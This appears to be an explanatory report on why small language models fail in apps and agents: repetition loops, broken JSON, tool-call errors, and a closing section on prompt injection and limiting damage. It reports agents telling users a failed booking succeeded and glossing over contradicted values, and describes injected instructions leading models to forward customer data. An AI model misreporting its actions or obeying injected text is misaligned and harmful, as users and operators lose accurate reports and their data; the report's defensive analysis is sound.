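A model can get stuck repeating itself, which developers call a doom loop. It predicts each token from all the text so far, so once a sentence has appeared twice, repeating it again is often the most likely continuation. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper introducing a family of Arabic-centric models, cites earlier work showing that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of another.

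Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, traces the start of loops to hard steps, where no token is clearly the most likely and the model tends to choose words it overuses in general. In an early version of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, "the" began 11.4% of loops, and "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together began another 12.8%. A model that writes "Alternatively" may restart the same line of reasoning, fail at the same point and write "Alternatively" again.

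At temperature zero, a model cannot leave a loop once it is established. Higher temperatures make leaving possible, but the loop can still repeat many times. Suppose a loop is ten tokens long and each token has a 99% chance of being sampled. The model then has about a 10% chance of leaving the loop on each pass. If repetition raises each token's probability to 99.9%, that chance falls to about 1%. Liquid AI still saw significant looping at a temperature of 0.67.

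### How often small models loop

The best figures come from Liquid AI, which sells small models and measured these rates itself.

| Model | Loops before (%) | Loops after (%) | Change in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 15.7 | 0.4 | Preference training, then reinforcement learning |
| LFM2.5-2.6B, early version | 10.2 | 1.4 | Correcting the token that starts the loop |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.9 | 1.0 | Correcting the token that starts the loop |

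The rates for the second and third models probably overstate looping in ordinary use, because they come from prompts that need a lot of reasoning, such as hard mathematics. The highest reported rate is for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which loops in over 50% of cases in reasoning mode. That figure comes from ZenML's *Pre-training and Deploying Small Language Models for Edge Devices* (2026), a summary of a talk by Liquid AI's head of pre-training. The summary doesn't describe the test, and Liquid AI competes with Qwen. Still, looping could help explain why turning on reasoning mode lowered the model's instruction-following score in Qwen's own results.

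Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* breaks the first row down by training stage. Supervised fine-tuning only lowered the loop rate from 15.7% to 15.0%. Preference training then cut it to 4.3%. For each prompt, the developers generated five replies with random sampling and one at temperature zero, and used any reply that looped as an example to avoid. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeated phrases lowered the rate to 0.4%. Training an adapter on examples of good replies is supervised fine-tuning, so it probably won't stop a model from looping.

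The method in the other two rows is more targeted. Liquid AI collects looping replies, defining a loop as a passage that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters, and finds the first token of the first repeat. It then trains the model to prefer up to 20 plausible alternatives to that token, at that position only. Training for too long degraded the model and often created new loops, so Liquid AI stopped early. Benchmark scores rose after training, which the company attributes entirely to the reduction in looping. It has published the code.

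Researchers disagree about whether small models loop more than large ones. Liquid AI says that small reasoning models are more prone to looping, but *Circular Reasoning* (2026) tested models of many sizes and found no significant correlation. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) may reconcile the two. It reports that looping became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved, then worsened again with reasoning models, whose training text is full of backtracking. The *Jais 3* developers applied the targeted method to all six of their models, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, so they evidently did not regard looping as a small-model problem. Whether a model writes out its reasoning is probably a better guide to its risk of looping than its parameter count.

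Stopping the repetition doesn't always produce an answer. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) tested small internal edits to Google's Gemma 4 models. In E2B and E4B, the edits still reduced quick loops when the models could write 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The 26- and 31-billion-parameter versions often kept correcting themselves instead, and one spent thousands of tokens on the title of one television episode. The paper's explanation is that suppressing repetition can't supply a missing fact. If so, small models could have the same problem after the edits, since they store fewer facts.

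Operators who can't retrain a model can try to reduce loops by changing its sampling settings. A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens already used, but Liquid AI calls it a band-aid that can degrade performance. The penalty is especially risky for JSON, which must repeat quotation marks and field names. Raising the temperature reduces loops but makes the model choose worse tokens. Before its special training, Liquid AI's model scored better at higher temperatures because it looped less, and afterwards it did best near zero. This complicates the common advice to use temperature zero for structured output, at least for a model that writes out its reasoning first.

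### Answers that never arrive

A loop ends when the reply reaches its length limit, usually before the model has given an answer. Most benchmarks score this as a wrong answer. Yang and Hou (2026) count missing answers separately from wrong ones in their July preprint, *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*. They sent 150 mathematics problems and 150 multiple-choice science questions to three Qwen and two DeepSeek models with thinking turned off. They recorded why each reply ended and whether it contained an answer before judging whether the answer was right.

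Yang and Hou limited replies to 2,048 tokens. On the mathematics problems, 49 of 450 Qwen replies (10.9%) hit the limit without a final answer, compared with 5 of 300 DeepSeek replies (1.7%). None of the 750 replies to the science questions did. When they raised DeepSeek's limit to 8,192 tokens, all five unfinished replies reached an answer, and three were correct.

These are hosted models, larger than those on phones, and the preprint doesn't report how many of the unfinished replies were loops. The distinction matters even more on a phone. Oliveira, the developer of the word game described earlier, puts the typical working memory of a compressed model on a phone at 4,096 tokens, shared by the prompt and the reply. The runtime normally reports why generation stopped, so an app can detect a reply that hit its limit and either allow more tokens or show an error. It gets no such signal when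 a reply is complete but wrong.

The ranking also depended on the grading method. A simple rule-based grader put DeepSeek 7.9 points behind Qwen on the mathematics problems. After three judge models rechecked answers that the rules might have wrongly rejected, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. The recheck covered 70 DeepSeek answers but only 24 from Qwen at that limit, so neither ranking is reliable. The counts of missing answers don't depend on the judges.

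### A word game and its broken replies

Oliveira's account of his Android game, which ran on Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3 0.6B, is the most detailed record of format failures in a real app. He sorts them into five kinds.

| Failure | Example | How often | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken format | JSON inside code fences; "dicas" instead of "hints" | Fences in most early replies, then 20–30% | Several parsers tried in turn |
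| Ignored limits | A seven-letter word when the prompt asked for five | 30–50%, then 10–15% | Words from a curated list |
| Worsening output in a session | Nearly identical hints for different words | After about 3 puzzles (Qwen3) or 5–7 (Gemma 4) | Fresh sessions |
| Slow generation | A blocked screen for one to three minutes | Every user | A much shorter task |
| Differences between models | A prompt tuned for one model works worse on another | Intermittent | Supporting only two models |

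Code fences, the marks programmers put around code in documents, are common in training text, and the models often added them even when the prompt forbade them. Oliveira's first parser removed the fences. A second searched the reply for anything shaped like a JSON object. A third ignored the field names and guessed each field's role from the type of its value. The app needed the third parser for 15 to 20% of the replies it could read from Qwen3 0.6B.

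Fewer than 5% of replies contained corrupted characters, apparently because the runtime sometimes split a character between two tokens. The app removed these characters before parsing the JSON, since any one of them would stop the parser.

Better prompts reduced word-length errors. Oliveira put "CRITICAL" before the length rule and gave an example of a word that would be rejected. When a reply failed, he included the reason in the next prompt, for example that the word had seven letters when the game needed five. The remaining 10 to 15% error rate was too high for a released game, so he switched to a curated list.

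He had already cut the number of fields in each reply from seven on the first day to two on the third. If each field independently goes wrong with probability $p$, a reply with $n$ fields is entirely right with probability $(1-p)^n$. Oliveira says that going from five fields to two roughly doubled the success rate, which implies an error rate of about 21% per field:

$$(1-0.21)^5 \approx 0.31 \qquad (1-0.21)^2 \approx 0.62$$

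Errors in one reply are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows why removing a field can help more than rewording its instructions. He dropped two of the five hints because they were consistently poor, and dropped the category because the game never used it. After the last change, each puzzle took one to two seconds instead of 15 to 30.

One developer recorded all this over five days. The speed measurements come from a single Pixel 7 Pro, and the finding on worsening output is based on about 15 manual sessions. The frequencies are estimates made while the prompts were changing, so they are a poor guide to another app's failure rate, but the kinds of failure seem more general. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025) had small models extract information from clinical notes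 and write it as JSON, YAML or XML. Software could read the JSON most often. Larger models and targeted prompts improved the results, and longer documents made them worse.

Training on the format also helps, though perhaps not enough. Liquid AI's IFStruct benchmark has 2,000 prompts that ask for JSON or YAML in a given structure. Liquid AI runs each prompt once and checks the reply with a program. The company's 350-million-parameter model passed 21.1% of the prompts before reinforcement learning targeted at this test and 44.9% after, according to Hugging Face's *Add IFStruct v1.0 evaluation result for LiquidAI/LFM2.5-350M*, which copies the figures from the company's table.

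### Forcing a valid format

Constrained decoding prevents most format errors by restricting which tokens the model may write. The developer supplies a schema that lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid reply and sets the probability of all others to zero. Apple's guided generation is a version of this.

Suppose the model is filling in the heating engineer's booking and reaches a field called "house_number" that must hold a whole number. It gives "twelve" a probability of 60%, "12" 25% and "21" 5%, with the remaining 10% on other words. Only "12" and "21" fit the schema, so their probabilities rise in proportion, to 83% and 17%. The constraint turns a reply the booking software would reject into one it will probably read correctly.

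If the engineer never mentioned a house number, the model might put 95% of its probability on "unknown" and spread the rest over numbers. The schema forbids "unknown", so the software discards that 95% and the sampler picks a number. The result is valid JSON with an invented address. Without the constraint, the model would probably have written "unknown", which a schema check would catch. A developer can reduce this risk by letting the field be empty, though the model still has to leave it empty when the number is missing.

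In Oliveira's game, constrained decoding would have prevented the code fences and translated field names. A rule allowing exactly five letters would have fixed the length too, but a model about to write "estufa" could then have produced "estuf", which isn't a word. Liquid AI's *IFStruct* describes the same limit, that constraints enforce valid syntax but can't make a model choose the right fields or values. A constraint can't guarantee a complete reply either. If a text field has no maximum length, the model can loop inside it until it reaches the token limit and never write the closing bracket.

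Enforcing a schema may also make a small model worse at the task itself. In a single-author preprint, *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) argues that models under 3 billion parameters have limited capacity to follow a schema and solve a task at the same time. This is plausible, because a strict schema can block the intermediate reasoning that helps a model reach an answer. A common workaround is to let the model reason freely and apply the schema only to the final part, which means generating extra tokens on a phone. The same limits apply when the JSON is a tool call.

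### A formula for when output turns bad

Loops show that a model's earlier output can determine what it writes next. The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Huo argue that a related effect can turn a good answer bad, and that a formula predicts when this will happen. The first version of the formula, in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), covers a single attention head, one of the many components that set how much weight each earlier word gets in predicting the next.

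Their model represents each type of content as a vector, a list of numbers. The attention head takes a weighted average of the vectors for everything written so far, and the next output is the type whose vector has the largest dot product with that average. The dot product multiplies the two vectors' numbers pairwise and adds the results, so it is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions.

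Problems arise if the bad content matches the good content better than the good content matches itself. This can happen when the bad vector points in a similar direction but is longer. Each good output then moves the average towards the good vector, which raises the bad content's score faster than the good content's.

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, a paper on legal work that Johnson and Huo co-wrote, give a worked example. Good content is the vector (0.8, 0) and bad content is (0.9, 0.5). The conversation already contains four neutral items, each (0.4, −0.3), and two items from an unusual question, each (−0.2, −0.2). The scores then change as the model writes good outputs:

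| Good outputs so far | Score for good | Score for bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.297 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.398 | 0.370 |
| 5 | 0.453 | 0.450 |
| 6 | 0.472 | 0.477 |

At first, the negative second numbers in the conversation count against the bad content. Good outputs have a zero there, so they dilute this protection, and after six of them the bad content wins. The general formula for the number of good outputs before the turn is

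$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i \cdot B - P_i \cdot D)\, e^{P_i \cdot B / T}}{(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\, e^{B \cdot B / T}}$$

rounded up to a whole number. Here $B$ is the good vector, $D$ the bad one, $P_i$ each item in the conversation so far, and $T$ a constant, which is 1 in this example. The top measures how strongly the conversation favours good content, and the bottom measures how far each new good output tips the balance towards bad. The example gives 0.810 / 0.152 = 5.3, which rounds up to 6. The vectors are invented for illustration and don't come from a real model. Restrepo and colleagues call the single-head model an intentional simplification.

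*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, February 2026) tested the formula on six open models of 124 to 410 million parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. To apply the formula to a whole model, Johnson and Huo replaced all its layers and heads with one effective head and took the good and bad vectors from the average internal activations for six phrases each. They compared the predictions with the models' output in 18 combinations of model and prompt, on subjects such as whether the Earth is flat.

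The formula correctly predicted whether the output would turn bad immediately or later in 16 of 18 cases, or 15 of 16 when two cases judged too close to call are excluded. A rule that always predicts bad output from the start was right in 13 of the 18, so the formula gained only three cases, too few to rule out luck. Because the output was bad immediately in those 13 cases, the experiment barely tested the more striking claim that a predictable run of good output comes first.

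The task was also easier because a sentence counted as bad if it was harmful, wrong, off-topic or garbled. Models of the GPT-2 generation often ramble, so it isn't hard to predict that one will soon write an off-topic sentence.

Johnson and Huo also compared the vector-based labels with the meaning of whole sentences. The two agreed in 16 of 18 cases, and both disagreements involved negation. The vector for "The Earth is not flat" is close to the one for "The Earth is flat", so the formula treats the correction like the false claim. This is a serious limit for safety because refusals and warnings often contain negations. For example, a warning against mixing two cleaning products shares nearly all its words with an instruction to mix them.

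Johnson and Huo propose running the formula on the device as a monitor, which is attractive because it needs only a few dot products per token and no server. But a developer would first have to choose good and bad phrases for each subject, and six phrases were too few to determine the direction of the effect in many individual cases. The six models also lack the instruction and refusal training of current products. They accept that such training can shift the turning point or suppress it for particular prompts, but argue that the underlying competition remains. As evidence from a large model, they cite a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o replies. They couldn't compute the formula for that model because its internal vectors are private, and the figure could have many other explanations.

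The formula is one explanation of how a model could go wrong after a good start, but an operator can't yet use it to predict when a current 3-billion-parameter model will.

### Different answers to the same question

Above temperature zero, the sampler's random choices make answers vary from run to run. Liquid AI ran each test five times at a temperature of 0.6 when evaluating its thinking model. In those runs, Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode averaged 81.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, or about 15 problems. On an instruction-following test, the standard deviation was only 0.1 points. Individual answers vary more than the scores do, because a question that changes from right to wrong can offset one that changes from wrong to right.

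Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, the same prompt can get different replies. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a hosted service, the order can depend on how the server groups one user's request with others. The difference is usually harmless, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can decide which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ.

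Yang and Hou's test on science questions gives a rough idea of how often this changes the result. They ran the same 450 combinations of model and question twice at temperature zero, with length limits of 8,192 and 2,048 tokens. No reply reached the lower limit, so the change shouldn't have affected the answers, but two that were wrong in the first run were right in the second. Yang and Hou caution that hosted calls at temperature zero may not repeat exactly. Short multiple-choice answers are the easiest kind to repeat, and long free text has many more places where a near-tie can go either way.

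A small model on a phone should give more repeatable answers, since it handles one request at a time on the same chip with the same software. Answers may still differ between phones because another chip or runtime version may round differently, so an operator trying to reproduce a customer's problem on a different handset may get a different answer. Repeatable answers can still be wrong, but they make faults easier to investigate if the operator has recorded the full prompt and settings. When answers vary, a single test run can miss a failure, so testers often sample each prompt several times.

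## Errors when a small model calls tools

Software acts on a tool call as soon as it arrives, so a call with a wrong value can book a visit or change a customer's record before anyone reads the call. An agent is a program in which a model makes repeated tool calls and uses each result to choose the next step, so one wrong call can cause errors in later calls.

### One tool call, step by step

Booking the return visit to number 12 that the heating engineer requested for Tuesday takes seven steps, and each has typical failures.

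1. The app adds a description of each tool to the prompt, with its name, its purpose and the fields it needs. If a description is out of date, or the chat template drops it, the model works from wrong information. This is silent.
2. The model either calls a tool or answers in text. A small model may reply "Your visit is booked for Tuesday" without calling anything. This is silent until Tuesday.
3. The model picks a tool. An invented tool name is loud, because the software can't find it. A real but unsuitable tool, such as one that books a new installation, is silent.
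4. The model fills in the arguments. A missing field is loud if the software checks for it. House number 21 instead of 12 is silent, and forcing a valid format does nothing to prevent it.
5. The software carries out the call. An error message is loud. A timeout is loud but ambiguous, since the server may have made the booking before the connection dropped, and a second attempt can then book two visits. A normal-looking reply with an out-of-date value is silent.
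6. The app adds the result to the prompt, and the model reads it. The model may overlook the words "provisional, awaiting confirmation", which is silent.
7. The model tells the engineer what happened. If it reports a failed booking as done, a loud failure at the fifth step becomes a silent one for the engineer, who sees only the model's sentence.

A valid call can also break a business rule, for example by booking a visit on the engineer's day off. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, classifies this as a silent failure. Vinay also warns that when a model makes an invalid call, developers often waste time looking for the fault in the outside service.

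### How errors add up over several calls

The success rates of the calls in a job multiply, like those of the fields in Oliveira's replies. If each call is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that ten calls all go right is

$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$$

so about one job in four contains an error. To get 95% of ten-call jobs right, the model would need to be right on about 99.5% of calls.

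Real errors are not independent. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs of ten calls each and gets 30 of the 1,000 calls wrong, a per-call success rate of 97%. If the 30 errors fall in 30 different jobs, 70 jobs succeed. If they all fall in three jobs, because the model fails on one customer's records, 97 succeed. An operator can't tell from the per-call rate alone where in this range a product lies, so it makes more sense to count finished jobs.

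Retrying helps only when a failed call raises an error. Suppose 2% of calls raise an error and another 1% fail silently. If the app retries each call that raises an error once, the success rate rises to about 98.9% for a single call and 90% for ten calls in a row. More retries add almost nothing, because silent failures never trigger one.

### Errors carried into later calls

The simple formula also assumes that the tenth call is as easy as the first. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, an August 2026 preprint by Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, tested this with artificial tasks. Each tool turned one number into another by a hidden formula, and the model had to pass the result to the next tool. Whether the number was odd or even determined which tool came next. The model did each task twice, once with a correct history of the earlier calls and once with its own history. The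 table shows the share of correct calls for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Calls in the task | Correct history (%) | Model's own history (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 69.2 | 59.2 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 36.5 |
| 6 | 57.2 | 17.9 |
| 8 | 54.3 | 17.4 |

The middle column falls because the model gets worse as the text it reads grows. The right-hand column falls much faster because one wrong choice changes every number after it. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with 47.5% against 15.0% at six calls. Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 calls, so the tasks were too easy to show anything about models of that size. Only 23 tasks had eight calls, and few real products choose tools by whether a number is odd, so the percentages don't apply to other products.

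The right-hand column doesn't show whether the model started making senseless calls after a mistake or carried on sensibly with the wrong number, because the test marked a call as correct only if it matched the expected sequence exactly. Once the model had a wrong number, it had no way to work out the expected one, so it scored zero on all 869 calls that followed an error.

Noorain and colleagues then rescored the saved replies, giving credit for any call that followed correctly from the number the model had, even if that number was wrong. By this measure, an earlier error made Llama 3.1 8B about 15% less accurate and the 7B model about 32% less accurate, with wide margins of error on both. Most of the apparent collapse therefore came from models applying the rule about as well as before, but to a wrong number. Because those later calls are valid and raise no error, there is good reason to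 check the first result in a chain more carefully than the last.

### A larger model or better software

When a small model fails as an agent, the operator can switch to a larger model or repair the software around it. Two studies from 2026 support opposite choices.

In *When Agents Fail to Act*, Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) built a system that checks invoices against a company's records. One agent reads the invoice, another queries and updates a database, and a third decides whether the two match. They ran 1,980 test tasks, half of them with scanned images. They sorted the failures into 12 types, one for each combination of three tools and four kinds of error: a missing or malformed call, wrong arguments, an error while the tool ran, and a result that broke a later step. The open models ran in a 4-bit format at temperature zero.

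| Qwen2.5 model | Tasks completed (%) | Tasks lost to a missing or malformed call (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 13.9 | 83.0 |
| 7B | 57.3 | 41.5 |
| 14B | 96.6 | 3.3 |
| 32B | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 72B | 95.1 | 4.9 |

The paper's 89% error rate for the 3B model refers to one type of error on the scanned invoices, in which the model never properly called the database update. In a sample of 200 failures from three small models, about 68% were omissions, in which the model answered in ordinary text instead of calling a tool. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B stated the payment amount for an invoice without querying the database. In the other 32% of failures, the model tried to call a tool but got the name, the fields or the JSON wrong.

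Huang and colleagues conclude that a model needs at least 14 billion parameters for production use. At that size, success rates were 96.6% to 97.4% on the three kinds of hardware they tried. Most definitions would not count a model that large as small. An operator whose product runs on phones would have to send customers' data to a server to meet this minimum.

*What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, a September 2026 field record by Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, leads to a different recommendation. The four researchers contribute to LibreDB Studio, an open-source program for working with databases, and over eleven days they recorded 8,199 runs of its agent with 39 local models and one hosted model. The software judged each run, and it rejects any report whose claims don't cite a result produced in that run.

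Of the 2,100 failed agent runs that could be linked to a particular model, 1,590 (75.7%) used at least one tool before failing, which is hard to explain if small models simply can't act as agents. In the largest group, 761 runs, the model used tools and had time left, but the server never received an acceptable answer. The model made no tool calls and stopped before its time ran out in only 363 runs.

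The details of those 761 failures make the argument persuasive. Some models wrote a complete tool call into their ordinary reply, where the software didn't check for it. Others put the right values in the wrong fields, such as a database command in the field for the type of change. In one run, the server sent a model a message to remove a field from one tool, although a related tool required that field, and then failed the run because the field was missing.

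The researchers changed the server in five ways but left the models and prompts the same. Most of these changes let the server accept calls whose meaning was clear despite a misplaced or misnamed field.

| Model | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Cogito 8B | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| GLM-4 | 0 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
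| Mistral NeMo 12B | 18 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 18 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

Having the server accept more calls seemed to matter more than improving its error messages. One model sent the same misplaced fields four times after the server had named the fields it required. In a study by Gumaan of models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, seeing a failed call in the conversation raised the chance of repeating it from 6% to 54%. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed about three quarters of the repetition.

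The evidence doesn't fully support Bozoğlan and colleagues' claim that most of the failing models had found something true and then lost it when communicating with the server. Using a tool doesn't show that a model found the right answer. Of the 1,590 failed runs that used one, 434 ended with a report that the server rejected and 395 ran out of time. The researchers also chose the six models in the table because those models had scored badly, so some improvement was likely by chance alone. They describe the gains as field observations, not the results of a controlled experiment.

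The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Most of the sampled failures in the invoice system were missing calls, which a tolerant server could not have repaired. But it could have handled some of the malformed calls, such as "database_query" for a tool named "db_query_tool". The models also belong to different generations. In the database agent, Qwen3 4B passed all 30 runs in its best session, and the older Mistral 7B passed 5. Even 30 passes on six repeated tasks do not rule out a failure rate of several percent.

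An operator can find out which problem a product has by reading a sample of failed runs, including the arguments of refused calls. The LibreDB team's normal logs left out those arguments, and the faults stayed hidden for ten days. If the arguments contain the right values in the wrong place, the software needs repair, and the repair helps every model. If the model made no call, a larger model may help, or the operator can stop leaving the decision to call a tool to the model.

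Some software faults don't show up in the logs. In LibreDB, a 3-billion-parameter model timed out on all five planning runs. The program running it had reserved memory for the longest text the model could accept, leaving the computer too little memory to answer quickly. With the text limited to 32,768 tokens, the model passed all five.

### Tools that fail without an error message

Fault injection means breaking a tool on purpose to test how an agent copes. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), a single-author October preprint, used this method in 1,920 trials with six hosted models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The tasks ran in simulated systems, such as ones for travel booking and share trading. In each faulty trial, one tool call timed out, named a tool that had disappeared, failed because of a renamed field, or returned a wrong value that looked normal, such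 as a number off by 20% to 60%.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an error message and in 58.8% of trials where it returned a wrong value without one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials in which nothing had gone wrong. If they would have reported problems at that rate regardless of the result, they detected the wrong value in only about 44% of cases.

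Recovery is harder to measure, because two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 60.4% when a tool silently returned a wrong value, and only a missing tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%. But the system can end in the right state while the user gets a wrong answer, because an agent may only read a wrong value and pass it on. In 39% of the trials with a silent fault, the agent used or reported the value as if it were correct, and some agents glossed over the contradiction with what they had said earlier.

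Neither reasoning nor an instruction to check the result of every tool call improved fault detection. The reasoning versions of the models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions, though they changed their next step more often. With the instruction, detection of silent faults stayed at about 60% in the one pair of models that Kraishan tried.

Some of the missed faults may have been impossible to spot. *SSCBench* (2026) describes runs where a later call reveals the true value, runs where it does so too late, and runs where the agent never sees anything that contradicts the false value. An agent that trusts a plausible number with no evidence against it has not necessarily done anything wrong, and a detection rate does not separate these cases.

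In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks in which every fault left a way to reach the right answer, such as a retry or a second source. The best model solved 51.3% of them. After the first failure, models most often called the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of cases. On a sample of 200 tasks, ten extra rounds of attempts raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points.

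Hints about a faulty service helped much more than LibreDB's messages about misplaced fields. The larger models in the hint experiment may be better at using feedback, or models may find it easier to work around a broken service than to correct their own formatting. An app can supply a hint when it knows that a service is down, but not when it doesn't know that a value is stale.

Neither fault-injection study included a model known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Small models would probably notice silent faults less often than large ones, since spotting a wrong value depends on knowing what a plausible one looks like, but the studies didn't measure this.

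### The case for small models in agents

Nvidia's position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* makes the best-known argument for using small models in this role. It argues that an agent uses very little of what a large model can do, because its prompts confine it to a few narrow tasks that it repeats thousands of times. The code around the model also needs one exact format every time, and a small model fine-tuned on that format suits this better than a general-purpose model that can produce many. Fine-tuning takes a few hours on a GPU, and small models are much cheaper to run. Every call the agent makes can become training data for the next version. The agent can still call a large model for open-ended steps.

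The paper argues that agents break problems into steps so simple that a large model's broader understanding of language adds little, and that fine-tuning can supply what a small model lacks. This is its reply to the main objection, that a large model of the same generation will do better on any task because it understands language better. As evidence, it cites Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, which beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling.

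In the LibreDB record, parameter count was a poor guide to which models worked. Qwen3 4B matched a 35-billion-parameter model from a later Qwen version, while Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, passed only 10 of 30 runs.

The invoice study is harder to reconcile with the argument, since checking invoices is the kind of narrow, repetitive job the position paper describes. The small Qwen models were not fine-tuned for the task, so their poor results don't refute the claim about specialists. But Functionary's 8-billion-parameter model, from a family built for tool calling, completed only 7.5% of the tasks. General training in tool calling does not seem to replace training on the operator's own tools.

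Breaking a job into simpler steps also creates more places for it to fail. Replacing one step that succeeds 90% of the time with three that each succeed 97% of the time raises the overall success rate only to 91%, and replacing it with five lowers the rate to 86%. Decomposition helps only if the simpler steps are much more reliable, or if software can check the result between steps.

Training on past calls also has risks. The position paper suggests keeping the calls from workflows that succeeded, but software often records success wrongly. In LibreDB, the model stopped by itself in 2,204 runs, and the software logged these as normal finishes, but 1,405 of them had not answered the question. Training on every run marked "succeeded" would teach the model to stop early. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, as described earlier.

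Falling back on a large model works only if the system can detect that the small one has failed. It can detect a refused call, but not a call that goes through with the wrong house number. Judging by the audit of Apple's model, a small model's stated confidence can't be used to catch such errors.

Sharma and Mehta use illustrative, not measured, figures in which an 8-billion-parameter model produces executable calls 97.9% of the time and a large model does so 89.4% of the time. Their comparison applies schema enforcement only to the small model. An executable call can also still be wrong, for example by booking the wrong house.

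The argument is strongest for what the position paper calls code agency, in which ordinary code runs the workflow and the model only handles language. In the invoice study, about 1,640 of the 3B model's roughly 1,700 failures were missing or malformed calls to update the database. A program that always updates the database with figures the model extracts would remove most of those failures, though some of the figures would be wrong. The evidence for letting a small model choose its own steps is much weaker and depends heavily on which model and server the operator uses together.

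### Prompt injection

None of the position paper's seven main arguments deals with hostile input, which is a serious gap because an agent reads text that strangers wrote. A model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any text that a tool fetches as one sequence of tokens. It is trained to give these parts different weight, but no separate mechanism stops it from following an instruction in the wrong part. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting an instruction in a web page, email or document that the model reads while doing something else. If the heating engineer asks for a summary of a customer's email, and the email tells the assistant to forward the customer list, a vulnerable model with access to the list and to outgoing mail may forward it.

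*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on synthetic documents containing injected instructions. On average, the instructions worked 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% against Llama 3.1 8B, 83.8% against Mistral-7B, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-4o is about as old as the small models, and its rate is further from Claude Sonnet 5's than from Qwen's, so newer training probably matters at least as much as size.

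Models follow injected instructions far less often when the instructions are on web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), small models followed them 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for large models and 0.6% for medium and closed-source models. Small models recognized the attack in only 4.8% of cases, compared with 25.1% for closed-source models, so they are also the least likely to warn the user. They often failed to produce any usable output on long pages, which accounts for some of the injections they didn't follow.

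*More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that instructions hidden in tool results got Llama 3.1 8B to leak information nearly 100% of the time, and that such leaks often go unnoticed because the agent still completes the user's task. It also found that larger models were more vulnerable to injected text that resembles an ordinary user request, because they follow instructions better.

Using a large model reduces the risk of prompt injection but doesn't remove it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to attack large models, in which attacks succeeded most often in the tool-use setting, at 4.82% of attempts. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested current models with injections that aimed for a result close to what the user had asked for. In a booking app, such an injection might lead the model to book the right kind of visit at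 the wrong address. On a standard set of agent tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol followed 0.8% of ordinary injections on the first attempt. It followed 13.7% of the injections that aimed for a slightly wrong result on the first attempt, and 32.4% within three attempts.

### Limiting what a wrong call can do

No available model resists every prompt injection, and small models make many wrong calls even without an attacker, so the operator has to limit the damage a wrong call can cause. The same limits work against both problems because software can block a wrong call whatever the cause. Screening the text with a guard model can help, but the guard model can also make mistakes.

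The simplest limit is to give the model fewer permissions. The database agent in LibreDB can only read, so its worst mistake is a wrong report. The booking assistant needs access only to one engineer's jobs, and the app should enforce this through the account it uses, since an injection can override an instruction in the prompt. A model that reads customers' emails is also much less dangerous if it has no tool that can send data out.

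Actions that the operator can't undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers, should wait for a person to confirm them. The confirmation screen should show the fields of the actual call, such as "12 Mill Lane, Tuesday 13 October", because the model's own summary may differ from the call. The screen should also appear rarely, or people will approve it without reading. Sharma and Mehta suggest using a second model instead of human approval for payments and personal data. This protects less well against prompt injection, since the second model may read the same hostile text and follow it too.

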